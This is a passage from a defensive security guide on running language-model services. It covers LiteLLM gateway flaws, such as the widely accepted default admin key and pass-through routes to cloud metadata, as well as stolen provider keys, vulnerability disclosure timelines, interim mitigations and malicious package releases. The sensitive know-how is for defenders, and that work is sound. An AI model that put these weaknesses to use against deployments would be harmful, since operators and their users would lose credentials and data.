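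Surveys report larger benefits. The security vendor Akamai surveyed 1,200 people for its *State of Segmentation*, and organisations that had segmented most of their critical assets said they contained ransomware 11 hours faster. Akamai's later *Segmentation Impact Study Healthcare and Life Sciences* found that life sciences organisations with microsegmentation stopped ransomware in 31% less time. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and an organisation that can complete a difficult segmentation project probably has a better security team in other respects too. In Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study 2025*, more than 90% of organisations reported some form of segmentation, but only about 35% had microsegmentation.

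Dividing the network probably adds little delay to most connections in a chat service. Dube cites a 2020 experiment by Mujib and Sari in which microsegmentation in a data centre added very little delay and lost no data. That result should also hold for short text requests between a gateway and an inference server. It may not hold for GPU machines that share one model and exchange intermediate results throughout each answer, so operators should measure the delay before putting a firewall between those machines.

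## Securing the gateway and the credentials it holds

Segmentation limits what each machine can contact, but a gateway needs more connections than most machines do. In the nine-machine example, an intruder on the gateway can contact five machines (both inference servers, the retrieval database, the tool runner and the log server), compared with one from an inference server. The intruder can also read the customer database without breaking into another machine, because the tool runner carries out the gateway's requests. The firewall allows all of this traffic because it comes from the right machine on the right port.

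The gateway also holds the keys for every outside model provider it uses, and often for tools as well. An intruder who copies a provider key can normally use it from any computer, so the company's network rules can't block that use.

Attackers look for gateways for this reason. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems. The intruders tried to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the computing power. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises a report by Amazon, which ran decoy servers that imitated models from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Attackers used the decoys to run their own AI agents, so Amazon received the agents' instructions and notes. The agents searched the internet for gateways and chat tools, copied the provider keys stored there, tested them and pooled the ones that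 worked. They got in through unfinished installations, open management pages and default passwords, including LiteLLM's default administrator key. The notes covered hundreds of targets, but not every target was necessarily a successful theft.

### Wiz's scan of LiteLLM

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) presents Wiz's study of the open-source software LiteLLM. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on.

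Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that the search engine Shodan listed in February 2026 and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) adds that 191 of the 294 had no key set, so they would have accepted anything, and the other 103 still used the example key.

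LiteLLM calls this credential the master key. It gives full administrative control, and setting it turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key treated every caller as an administrator, so anyone who could reach it had access to the provider keys, the prompts and answers passing through, and the connected tools.

The 9.6% applies only to gateways reachable from the internet, whose operators had already skipped one precaution. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz thinks most were honeypots or test systems, so the two scans cannot be used to establish a trend. If the February list also contained honeypots, the share among real gateways could be lower, because a honeypot is likely to accept the best-known key.

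### Coding errors and features that depend on trust

Wiz also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search LiteLLM's code for places where the server might run a caller's input as code.

LiteLLM connects models to tools through MCP, and one flaw was in the separate login check for this route. Some users log in through an outside service such as GitHub, so a token that LiteLLM doesn't recognise may still be valid there. The faulty code therefore accepted every unrecognised token, even a meaningless one, and opened a session. The caller could then use any tool that the operator had opened to all keys. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways, and attackers have since exploited it. LiteLLM's documentation recommends opening low-risk tools, such as internal knowledge bases, to all keys, but a knowledge base is no longer low-risk if strangers can query it. Red Hat's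 *CVE-2026-12773*, which covers the same type of flaw, advises operators who cannot update to avoid opening tools to all keys.

Administrators can also add guardrails, small Python programs that check prompts and answers on the server. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) explains that LiteLLM confined this code and checked it for dangerous patterns when an administrator tested a guardrail, but not when they registered one. Registration immediately ran the code with full rights inside the gateway's container. The developers corrected this mistake, but the feature's security still depends on who has administrator access.

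LiteLLM's pass-through routes depend on the same trust. An administrator can create a route that forwards requests to any address, including private machines and the cloud's metadata service, which amounts to server-side request forgery by design. Version 2 of the metadata service doesn't prevent this, because LiteLLM can forward the headers that the service requires. Wiz obtained cloud credentials this way in a test, but The Hacker News found no report of it happening to a real deployment. The developers haven't changed the feature because their threat model treats administrators as trusted.

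| Weakness | What the caller needs | What the caller gains | Does an update remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty login check for tools | Any made-up token | Tools open to all keys | Yes |
| Administrator rights for everyone when no master key exists | Nothing | Full control of the gateway | Yes, but a default key remains dangerous |
| Unconfined guardrail code | Administrator rights | Full rights inside the container | Yes, for the missing checks |
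| Forwarding to any address | Administrator rights | Internal services and cloud credentials | No |

An attacker can reach the last two weaknesses through a default master key, but not through the faulty tool login, which does not give administrator rights.

This explains a disagreement over the guardrail flaw. Wiz calls it root-level code execution, while LiteLLM's developers rate it 2.1 out of 10 because exploiting it requires a privileged account. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) rates the tool flaw 8.8. The 2.1 rating is reasonable for a gateway with a secret administrator key, but it would have misled the operators of the 294 gateways that accepted the default key.

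It also assumes that ordinary users cannot become administrators, but in some versions of LiteLLM they could. Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reports that the security company Check Point found a way for any user, even one with read-only access, to reach administrative functions and take over the gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes another path from ordinary user to administrator. LiteLLM checks which routes a caller may use, except when the caller is a global administrator. Operators should therefore plan for the possibility that an attacker with any valid login gains every administrative feature.

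### Protecting administrative access

The operator should replace the default key first, because this takes minutes and needs no update. A key of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to guess. The operator should then send one request without a key and another with an invalid key, and check that the gateway rejects both. If strangers could have reached the gateway while the default key worked, the operator should also replace all the provider keys the gateway holds.

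The administrative interface should next come off the public network, since a strong key does not stop an attack that needs no login. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) lists such a flaw in LiteLLM, published on 6 December 2026, that lets attackers read files on the server. It is rated 10.0, the maximum severity, although OffSeq knows of no attacks that use it. The reverse proxy's list of permitted routes should therefore leave out the administrative ones, which administrators can reach from the management host. If only employees use the service, the whole gateway can sit behind the company's VPN.

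A list of permitted routes can contain mistakes, so separating administration from serving altogether is safer. Where the software allows it, the operator runs two copies of the gateway, one to answer users and another to change settings, which accepts connections only from the management zone. The serving copy reads its settings from a shared database through an account that can record usage but cannot change models, users or routes. An intruder who takes over this copy can still use the provider keys it has loaded, but cannot create a new administrator.

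Administrators should have personal accounts and keep the master key in secure storage for emergencies. If several people share the master key, administrators cannot tell from the logs which of them made a change.

### Short-lived keys for one purpose

Applications should not hold provider keys. The gateway can issue each application its own key, often called a virtual key, and use the provider key only when it forwards a request. A program that summarises support tickets might get a virtual key that allows one small model and no tools, has a spending cap and expires after an hour.

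*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) shows what a thief can do with a broad, long-lived key. At least nine AI developer platforms disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and Wiz traced two stolen company keys to one of them. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, the thief used one key to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's model service, and about 90% succeeded. The key's policy let the thief spread the calls over many regions, so Amazon's rate limits blocked only about 6% of them. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models, which the thief could not have reached with a key limited to one small model.

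A one-hour key would have expired long before the fourth day, but it would not have prevented the first test. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a much faster thief, who took decoy Amazon credentials from a honeypot and tried them on Bedrock within ten seconds. On average, a key stolen at a random moment has half its life left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour key and 45 days for one replaced every 90 days. The thief in Wiz's case made about 24,000 successful calls an hour, or about 12,000 in 30 minutes. Short-lived keys therefore still need narrow permissions and a spending cap.

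The application also needs a way to get its next key. If it uses a permanent password for this, a thief will take the password instead. Cloud platforms and Kubernetes can verify a running program's identity, so the application doesn't need to store a password. An intruder who stays on the application's machine can still request new keys, so short key lifetimes mainly limit the use of keys copied elsewhere.

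### Storing and replacing provider keys

Many provider keys remain valid until someone revokes them, so the operator has to store them carefully. In the October incidents, the attackers searched for environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program. hrbrmstr's thief requested many files where developers tend to leave credentials.

A secrets store encrypts keys, releases each one only to listed programs and records every release. It keeps keys out of configuration files, backups and container images. It cannot protect them from an intruder who controls the gateway, because the gateway needs the key in memory to send it to the provider. A small separate proxy can keep the provider key out of the gateway by adding it after the request has left. The intruder can still use the key through the proxy, but cannot copy it.

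Another flaw that Check Point found let attackers redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and capture the provider keys. An egress filter that lets the gateway contact only its listed providers would have prevented this, but a secrets store would not have. Keys can also leak through the gateway's records. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed in March that some custom guardrails had caused it to copy request headers, including keys, into usage logs and traces.

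To replace a key without interrupting the service, the operator creates a second one at the provider, puts it in the secrets store and confirms that the gateway is using it. They then revoke the old key and send a test request with it to make sure it no longer works.

LiteLLM's developers accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May 2026, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). They noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used it to gain control of the project's code repositories, and then released a malicious version of LiteLLM. The attackers in Amazon's report regarded keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, but this one was still useful after about five months.

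The last step is to narrow the gateway's cloud permissions. Its role should let it call the models it uses and access its own secrets, but not read other storage, start machines or switch to another role. An intruder who steals the role's credentials through a pass-through route then gains little beyond the access the gateway already had. If the gateway needs nothing from the cloud account, the operator can remove the role.

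### One gateway or one per team

Suppose a company has five teams of 20 people. Each team has two provider keys and one internal tool, and each key has a spending cap of $2,000 a month. The company can run one gateway for everyone or give each team its own.

| | One shared gateway | Five team gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keys exposed by one break-in | 10 | 2 |
| Tools exposed by one break-in | 5 | 1 |
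| Most a thief can spend in a month | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| User accounts on each gateway | 100 | 20 |
| Gateways to update and monitor | 1 | 5 |

With separate gateways, each break-in exposes two keys instead of ten, but there are five gateways to break into. If each gateway has an independent 5% chance of a break-in per year, the shared gateway loses an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 keys a year, and the five team gateways together also lose 5 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.5. Separate gateways raise the yearly chance of at least one break-in from 5% to 22.6%, but lower the chance of losing all ten keys from 5% to about one in three million.

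Separation helps more when attacks begin with a user's account, as with the flaw that let any user become an administrator. If each account has a 0.05% chance per year of giving an attacker control of its gateway, the shared gateway has about a 5% chance of a break-in each year, and each team gateway has a 1% chance. Separating the gateways reduces the average loss from 0.5 keys a year to 0.1.

These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the gateways fail independently. They probably run the same software, so one flaw would expose all of them, and a malicious release such as LiteLLM's in October could reach all five through the same update.

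Separate gateways also take more work. If each update takes an hour and there are two a month, updates would take 120 hours a year for five gateways instead of 24 for one. Teams that maintain their own gateways may fall behind on updates. If late updates raised each gateway's annual risk in the first calculation from 5% to 8%, the average loss would be 0.8 keys, more than with one shared gateway.

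Investigators also have to look in more places. Calls on the two stolen keys came about a minute apart, so Read and McCarthy concluded that a single operation was checking both. A team that saw only its own log would have noticed at most a few unexplained calls. Sending all logs to the same server largely solves this problem.

The risk of outages is a reason to run separate gateways. In September 2026, according to LiteLLM, a memory fault repeatedly crashed one customer's gateway processes and caused thousands of failed requests. In an earlier fault, the gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds when it lost contact with the database, and Kubernetes killed it. Running several copies of a shared gateway does not prevent such failures if every copy has the same fault and depends on the same database.

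For a company with few infrastructure staff, one well-defended gateway is usually the better choice. The staff can update it quickly, keep its settings consistent and watch one log. Wiz recommends treating gateways as Tier-1 assets, the most critical class, which is easier for a small staff to do with one gateway than with several. Each team should still have its own provider keys, so that the operator can revoke one team's keys without interrupting the other teams.

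A second gateway is worth maintaining when some users or tools are much riskier than others. If the company also serves the public, for example, the public gateway could hold two of the ten provider keys and no tool credentials. The other eight keys and all the tools would stay behind an internal gateway that the public cannot reach.

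## Finding and patching vulnerabilities

Keys with narrow permissions and a private administrative interface limit what an attacker can do with a flaw in the gateway, but the flaw remains until the operator installs a fixed version. Patching is a cycle. The operator lists the software in use, scans it for known vulnerabilities, decides which to fix first, tests the new version, installs it on every machine and checks that it is running. If a fix doesn't exist or will take too long to install, the operator turns off the affected feature or blocks requests that could exploit the flaw.

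### Listing and scanning the software

For the nine-machine chat service, the list would cover the gateway, inference servers, databases, GPU drivers, container images and model files. Each entry needs a version, a network address, an owner and a note of who can reach it.

A container image packages a program with the libraries it uses, and a flaw in a library can be as serious as one in the program. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how an attacker could take control of a vLLM server by combining a vLLM error message that reveals a memory address with a flaw in an image decoder from the libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports a similar combination in LiteLLM, where a feature for testing MCP servers ran commands without checking them, and a flaw in the web library Starlette let attackers use that feature without logging in. CISA added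 the LiteLLM flaw to its KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. It added the Starlette flaw only on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). An operator whose software inventory included LiteLLM but not its libraries would have had no reason to act on the September entry.

Many build tools can produce a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the libraries in an image. The GPU driver belongs to the host's operating system, so it won't be on the list and the operator has to record it separately.

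Model files belong on the list because loading one can be dangerous. Some older formats use pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. Even a file that contains only numbers can exploit a bug in the program that loads it. The operator should record each file's source and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

A scanner compares the list with databases of known vulnerabilities. These databases change every day even if the machines don't, so the comparison should run daily. It needs only the stored list, so it puts no load on the GPUs. A network scan also checks from outside by connecting to the company's own addresses and identifying the software that responds.

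### What scanners miss

Scanners miss servers that aren't on their target lists. Sysdig warns that teams often set up model servers outside the normal security review, and Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, says the same of gateways. The operator can look for these unlisted systems by scanning every port in the company's address ranges, since more than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found were not on the usual port. Cloud bills for GPU machines and payments to model providers can also reveal them.

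Unsafe settings are harder to detect because the software may be up to date. A current LiteLLM gateway with the example administrator key passes a version scan. So does an Ollama server open to the internet, because its lack of a login is documented and has no CVE. Version scans can also overstate a risk. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) covers a flaw in LMCache, a program that stores and shares KV caches for servers such as vLLM. Anyone who can connect to its separate cache server can run code there. By default, only programs on the same machine can connect, but the project's Kubernetes example opens the cache server on every network interface. A version scan gives the default and Kubernetes installations the same rating. The operator therefore also needs configuration checks, such as sending each server a request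 without a key.

The third gap is time, because a fix can come out long before any database mentions the flaw. Ollama's CVE-2026-7482 lets a stranger read parts of the server's memory, including prompts and keys, by uploading a specially made model file. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* gives the dates. A researcher at the security company Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama had a fix on 25 February. The next day the researcher warned Ollama that releasing the fix without a security label would leave operators exposed. MITRE, which runs the CVE system, did not answer a request for a CVE number sent on 2 March or a reminder sent on 26 March. Another organisation, Echo, assigned one on 28 April and published it on 1 May.

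*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) confirms that the release notes for the fixed version, Ollama 0.17.1, did not mention security. For the 65 days between the fix and the CVE, a scanner that relied on CVEs would have missed a vulnerable server. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates that 300,000 servers were exposed to the internet, but that is about 14 times the number Censys counted on one day in September 2025.

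The faulty tool login in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822, followed a similar course. The developers fixed it in April 2026, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822* dates the disclosure to 30 June. Wiz's honeypots recorded an attack on 7 July, one day before the CVE came out. The official record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), includes a CISA assessment from 9 July that still lists exploitation as "none". GitLab's dependency-scanning database entry, *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), is dated 22 July, 15 days after the attack.

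Even a published advisory can take days to reach scanners. Projects on GitHub often post advisories on their own security pages first, and GitHub copies them to its main database later. The delay was three days for LMDeploy's CVE-2026-33626 and almost four for LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42208. Many alerting tools read only the main database, so the operator should subscribe to the security page and releases of every project on the list.

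Routine updates also protect against flaws that nobody has announced. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that LiteLLM 1.83.9 and later versions fix the two flaws that Check Point described on 13 October. An operator who installed version 1.84.0 when it came out in April was safe from both flaws more than five months before Check Point described them.

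### How quickly attackers use new flaws

The table lists nine flaws in software that serves or manages language models.

| Flaw | Fix | Disclosure | First recorded attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | Version 2.52.0 | November 2025 | By August 2026 |
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | 25 February 2026 | 1 May (CVE); 5 May (Cyera) | None known by 10 May |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217 | 15 April | 10 April | 15 April (test requests); May (working attacks) |
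| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | Version 0.12.3 | 18 April (project page); 21 April (main database) | 22 April |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Version 1.83.7 | 20 April (project page); 24 April (main database) | 26 April |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | April | 30 June | 7 July |
| GPUStack, CVE-2026-102895 | Version 2.2.0 | 31 July | By 9 November |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | None by 7 October | 7 October | None reported by 7 October |
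| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-137657 | None named in the notice | 26 November | None known by 27 November |

The fastest attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after LMDeploy's advisory reached GitHub's main database. Sysdig found no public attack code at the time and concluded that the advisory had enough detail to build an attack. For LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42208, the interval was 36 hours and 7 minutes. Clark recorded attempts to read the database tables that hold keys, but saw nobody use a stolen key.

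On 15 April, Zenity Labs' honeypots received 520 identical requests that only checked whether a guessed key worked and whether the server would run submitted code. Requests that exploited CVE-2026-40217 did not arrive until May. Zenity's *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* therefore goes too far in counting the flaw as exploited within five days of disclosure.

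These dates are limited evidence of how soon attacks begin. Sysdig set up its LMDeploy decoy after the advisory appeared in the main database, so the decoy could not have recorded an attack in the three days before. But an individual operator's server will usually be attacked later than the first decoy. The dates for Ray and GPUStack show when somebody reported attacks, which may have begun much earlier. Security companies also have more reason to publish a case that took 12 hours than one that took six months, so the quick cases are not necessarily typical.

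They are still a good test of a patch schedule. Suppose an operator patches every 30 days (720 hours) and an advisory appears at a random moment. The wait until the next patch is equally likely to be any length up to 720 hours, so the average wait is 15 days, and the chance of a patch within 12.5 hours is 12.5 / 720, or 1.7%.

The next table gives the chance of patching before the first recorded attack under three schedules. It assumes that the fixed version was available when the project posted its advisory.

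| Patch cycle | LMDeploy, counting from main database (12.5 hours) | LiteLLM, counting from main database (36.1 hours) | LMDeploy, counting from project page (84.4 hours) | LiteLLM, counting from project page (127.2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.7% | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| 7 days | 7% | 21% | 50% | 76% |
| 1 day | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An operator who patched weekly but followed the project's page would have done about as well against the LMDeploy attack as one who patched daily but waited for the main database. Monthly patching does badly in every column.

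### Deciding what to fix first

Most advisories include a CVSS score, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but does not reflect where the operator has installed the software. A flaw scored 9.8 on a server that only one other machine can contact may be less urgent than one scored 7.5 on the public gateway.

The next consideration is whether a flaw is in the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws that CISA has evidence of attackers exploiting and gives US federal agencies a deadline for each. Agencies had three days for the flaw in Ray, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). They also had three days for a flaw in Kestra, a workflow tool that intruders had attacked in a case Microsoft investigated, and 14 days for the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws of 2 September.

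A KEV listing is a good reason to patch quickly, but waiting for one is risky because attacks can start weeks earlier. CISA took 57 days to list CVE-2026-59822 after Wiz first saw an attack, and the federal deadline came 71 days after that attack. Listing CVE-2026-42208 took about two weeks. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported that listing on 11 May. LMDeploy's CVE-2026-33626 was not in the catalogue when Sysdig described the attack on it.

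Some services also track weaker signs. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0* (2026) records five: publication, a public scanning template, public attack code, reported attacks, and traffic at OffSeq's own honeypots. For the LMDeploy flaw of 26 November, it had recorded only publication a day later. OffSeq warns that a missing sign is not evidence of safety. The April attack on LMDeploy supports this warning, because it happened when no attack code was public.

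A small operator can combine exposure and exploitation in a short schedule:

| Who can reach the flaw | Interim measure | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet, without a login | Within hours | Within a day |
| Any employee or customer with an ordinary login | Within a day | Within three days |
| Administrators only | Usually unnecessary | At the next weekly update |

A flaw with known attacks moves up one row. The deadlines are based on the attack times above, not on a published standard. An operator without night staff may have to rely on interim measures for the first few hours.

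### Measures for the time before a patch

Until a patch is installed, the simplest measure is to turn off the vulnerable feature if nobody needs it. For LMDeploy's CVE-2026-33626, Sysdig suggests disabling models that accept images, or using a reverse proxy to remove or rewrite image URLs. A company that uses the model only for text would not lose any functionality it uses by disabling image input.

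Filters are less certain, because they have to recognise every form of an attack without blocking legitimate users. For CVE-2026-42208, where the attack is hidden in the caller's key, Clark suggests blocking keys that contain quotation marks, brackets or database commands such as SELECT and OR. If valid keys consist of 22 random characters from a set of 64, and the filter matches the letters OR regardless of case, it will block about 2% of valid keys by chance (21 adjacent pairs × 4 / 4,096). A better filter accepts any key in the valid format, for example "sk-" followed by letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, and rejects everything else. This stops the attack because the attack needs a quotation mark.

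Ollama's memory flaw is easier to block. The attack uses three management routes, which upload a file, create a model from it and send the result elsewhere. A proxy that forwards only chat requests blocks all three. NewMaxx advises operators to restrict access before patching, because a patched Ollama server still lets anyone who can reach it create and upload models.

A mitigation can also fail because it blocks only one way of exploiting a flaw. *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (Jack, 2026) describes a flaw in GPUStack, which manages clusters of GPU machines. GPUStack treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. Many operators run a reverse proxy on the same machine, which makes every visitor's request appear local. Outsiders could also forge a header to make their requests look local. Filtering that header doesn't help if the proxy is on the same machine, because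 the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. The effective measure is to change the setting that trusts local requests.

Some flaws have no patch yet, so operators can only take interim measures. LMCache had no fixed version when the security company JFrog disclosed its flaw on 7 October. JFrog advised operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted cluster network, and pointed out that any host still able to connect could run code. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports a case outside language models, in which suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program. They gained full control of a university server when no patched release was available. Without a patch, the damage from such an attack depends on what else the server can reach.

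Each interim measure needs a test, an owner and an end date. Otherwise a filter may stay in place for years after the update, or someone may remove it before the update is complete.

### Denial-of-service flaws that need a patch

Rate limits do not protect against flaws that let a single request exhaust a server. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes such a flaw, CVE-2026-116177, in vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x. The Python library that opens images normally rejects very large ones, because a small compressed file can expand to fill far more memory. An image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels takes 2.7 GB of memory at three bytes per pixel, but if it is a single colour the file may be only a few megabytes. vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL models changed the library's size limit for the whole program, so a caller without a login could fill the server's memory.

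A cap of ten requests a minute would allow 27 GB of such images. Ferris recommends updating to 0.25.0 or, until then, requiring a login and restricting who may send images. Ferris wrote on 26 October that vLLM had patched the flaw that week, but The Hacker News reports that vLLM released the later version 0.30.0 on 22 September. The fix must therefore have been available for at least 34 days, and operators who kept up with routine releases already had it.

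Other vLLM flaws need even less traffic. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes a one-pixel image that stops the whole server if it runs an Idefics3-type model. The security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS lists another flaw, in which vLLM processes data from a logged-in caller before it applies its limits on length and number of requests, so tightening those limits has no effect. Version 0.26.0 fixes this flaw.

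The LMDeploy flaw of 26 November also exhausts memory, but through a route that connects machines in a cluster. Users do not need that route, so a proxy that forwards only listed routes already blocks it. The vLLM image flaw uses ordinary chat requests, which the proxy has to let through.

### Testing and installing the new version

The operator should test the new version on a machine with the same type of GPU and driver as the live servers. The operator can send a fixed set of requests, including the longest permitted prompt, an image and a tool request, and compare speed, memory use and errors with the old version. The answers need not match word for word, because small differences in calculation can change which tokens the model generates. If the new version uses 2 GiB more memory, the GPU in the earlier example has room for 53 conversations of 8,192 tokens instead of 55.

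Operators who update often have fewer changes to test each time. Ollama went from version 0.17.1 on 25 February to 0.23.2 on 7 May, six minor versions in 71 days, so an operator who updates every three months has many changes to test at once.

To update a GPU server without cutting off users, the operator sets the gateway to send it no new requests and waits for the running ones to finish. An 8,000-token answer takes 160 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The operator then starts the new version, loads the weights, sends a few test requests and returns the server to service. Loading 60 GiB of weights takes about half a minute from a disk that reads 2 GB a second. The restarted server has an empty KV cache, so it must process the full history of any conversation that continues there, and answers will start more slowly at first.

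How much capacity this removes depends on the number of servers. The chat service has two. If demand is at 70% of their combined capacity while one is out of service, the other can handle only 1.0 of the 1.4 servers' worth of work, and about 29% of the work would have to wait or fail. The operator could use an interim measure during the day and update at night, when one server is enough, or rent a third server for a few hours.

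Updating 20 servers one by one, at half an hour each, takes ten hours, which is barely within the 12.5 hours of the LMDeploy case. Updating four at a time takes two and a half hours and leaves 80% of capacity available. If one model runs across several machines, those machines normally need the same software version, so the operator has to update them together. Driver updates take longer because every program using the GPU must stop, and the machine usually has to restart.

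The operator should update one server first, watch it under real traffic before continuing, and keep the old container image available in case the new one fails. Returning to the old image also brings back the flaw, so interim measures should stay in place until every server runs the new version without problems.

### Checking that the fix works

Installing a patch does not replace a program that is already running. NewMaxx notes that an Ollama server remains vulnerable until it restarts, so the operator should check each running server's version against the inventory. The operator should then scan again and, if the developers provide a harmless test for the flaw, run it.

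Operators should check for newer advisories before choosing a version, because the version named in an advisory is sometimes still vulnerable. The NixOS security tracker describes a flaw in how vLLM handles numerical data that callers supply in place of text. An earlier fix had only turned the feature off by default, so operators who had turned it on were still vulnerable until version 0.13.0. GPUStack 2.2.0 fixed the false administrator rights, but Jack recommends 2.2.2 because of a second flaw in the login system.

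An update also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. GPUStack's advisory came out 101 days before CISA listed the flaw, and Jack advises treating any exposed server that stayed unpatched during that time as possibly compromised. Attackers may have created their own API keys, which still work after the update. After a late patch, the operator should look for unknown accounts and keys and replace every credential the server held. These steps are particularly important for Ollama's memory flaw because the attack causes no crash or error message.

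### When the update is malicious

Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, at about 08:30 UTC on 24 March 2026. PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, blocked them at 11:25, but users who had already updated to them had installed malware. The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to the attackers' domains. In version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

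The attackers had a PyPI access token that leaked in an earlier compromise of Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Scanners often run in the same automated system that builds and publishes software, and can read that system's secrets. The operator should run them separately, with read access to the software and no other credentials.

The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 55 minutes. A company that installed the newest version once a day, at a random time, had a 12% chance of getting one of them, while a company that rebuilt its software every hour was certain to get one. A rule against installing any release less than 24 hours old would have protected both.

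Such a delay should start when the package comes out, not when the operator hears about the flaw, so it need not conflict with the 12.5 hours in the LMDeploy case. If the fixed version of LMDeploy was available by the time the project published its advisory, it was already three days old when the main database listed the flaw. An operator who checked daily and installed every release once it was a day old would have had the fix by 20 April, two days before the attack. Under the same policy, the operator would have had the LiteLLM fix by 22 April, four days before the first attempt. A seven-day delay would have been too long in both cases.

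Version pinning means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. The operator should pin every library as well as the main program, and record a hash for each so that nobody can substitute a different file under the same version number. Pinning would have kept the March malware out until someone chose to update. But pinning also keeps old flaws in place if nobody reviews the pins, so it works best with a tool that proposes new versions once they reach the minimum age.

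A digital signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file, but not that the file is harmless. A provenance record links a package to the source code and build system that produced it. Requiring one could have exposed packages that the March attackers uploaded with only a stolen token. It would probably have helped less in October, when an attacker took over the project's code repositories before releasing a malicious version. Automatic updates without any signature check are worse. Ollama's Windows updater accepted every file as genuine, and in May NewMaxx advised users to turn it off because no fix was available.

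| Situation | Policy |
|---|---|
| Routine release | Wait a day, test, then install |
| New advisory, fix already more than a day old | Install as soon as tests pass |
| New advisory and new fix, with a reliable interim measure | Apply the measure now and install after a day |
| New fix, attacks under way, no interim measure | Review the changes and install at once, or take the service offline |
| No fix | Isolate the server or turn it off |

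In 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October, and tried to exploit at least four different flaws in it on servers or decoys. Always updating immediately therefore risked installing malware, while never updating left all of those flaws unpatched. Waiting a day before updating protects against a malicious release only if somebody else notices the malware within that day, as happened in March.

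### Evidence that faster patching prevents breaches

Quick patching ranked second among the security controls compared in Woods and Seymour's 2024 review. This is the broadest evidence for patching quickly, but it concerns organisations in general rather than language model services, and a correlation between patch speed and breaches can have other causes.

Companies that patch quickly may have fewer breaches partly because they have stronger security teams. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a strong team and a 4% chance of a breach each year, while the other 50 have a weak team and a 12% chance. If 40 of the strong teams and 10 of the weak ones patch quickly, the expected yearly breach rate is 5.6% for fast patchers and 10.4% for slow ones, even if patch speed has no effect. A survey would find that slow patchers had almost twice the risk. Comparing companies with similar staff and exposure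 would remove part of this error. It would also help to know which flaw the intruders used in each breach and how long a fix had been available.

Honeypots cannot settle the question either, because their operators don't run a matching group of patched servers. Real incidents give some evidence that patching helps. The GPUStack advisory reports an attack on a server running version 2.1.1, in which intruders exploited the flaw to open remote control sessions. Version 2.2.0 fixes the flaw, so it would have stopped that method, though perhaps not an intruder with another way in.

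STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes researchers' attempts to take control of LiteLLM servers. Patches in new versions kept breaking their method, so they had to find very different combinations of flaws for different versions, and ended up with four. Each of those updates would have made an attacker spend more time and effort, but the researchers still found a way into the next version.

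## Setting limits on requests, tokens and spending

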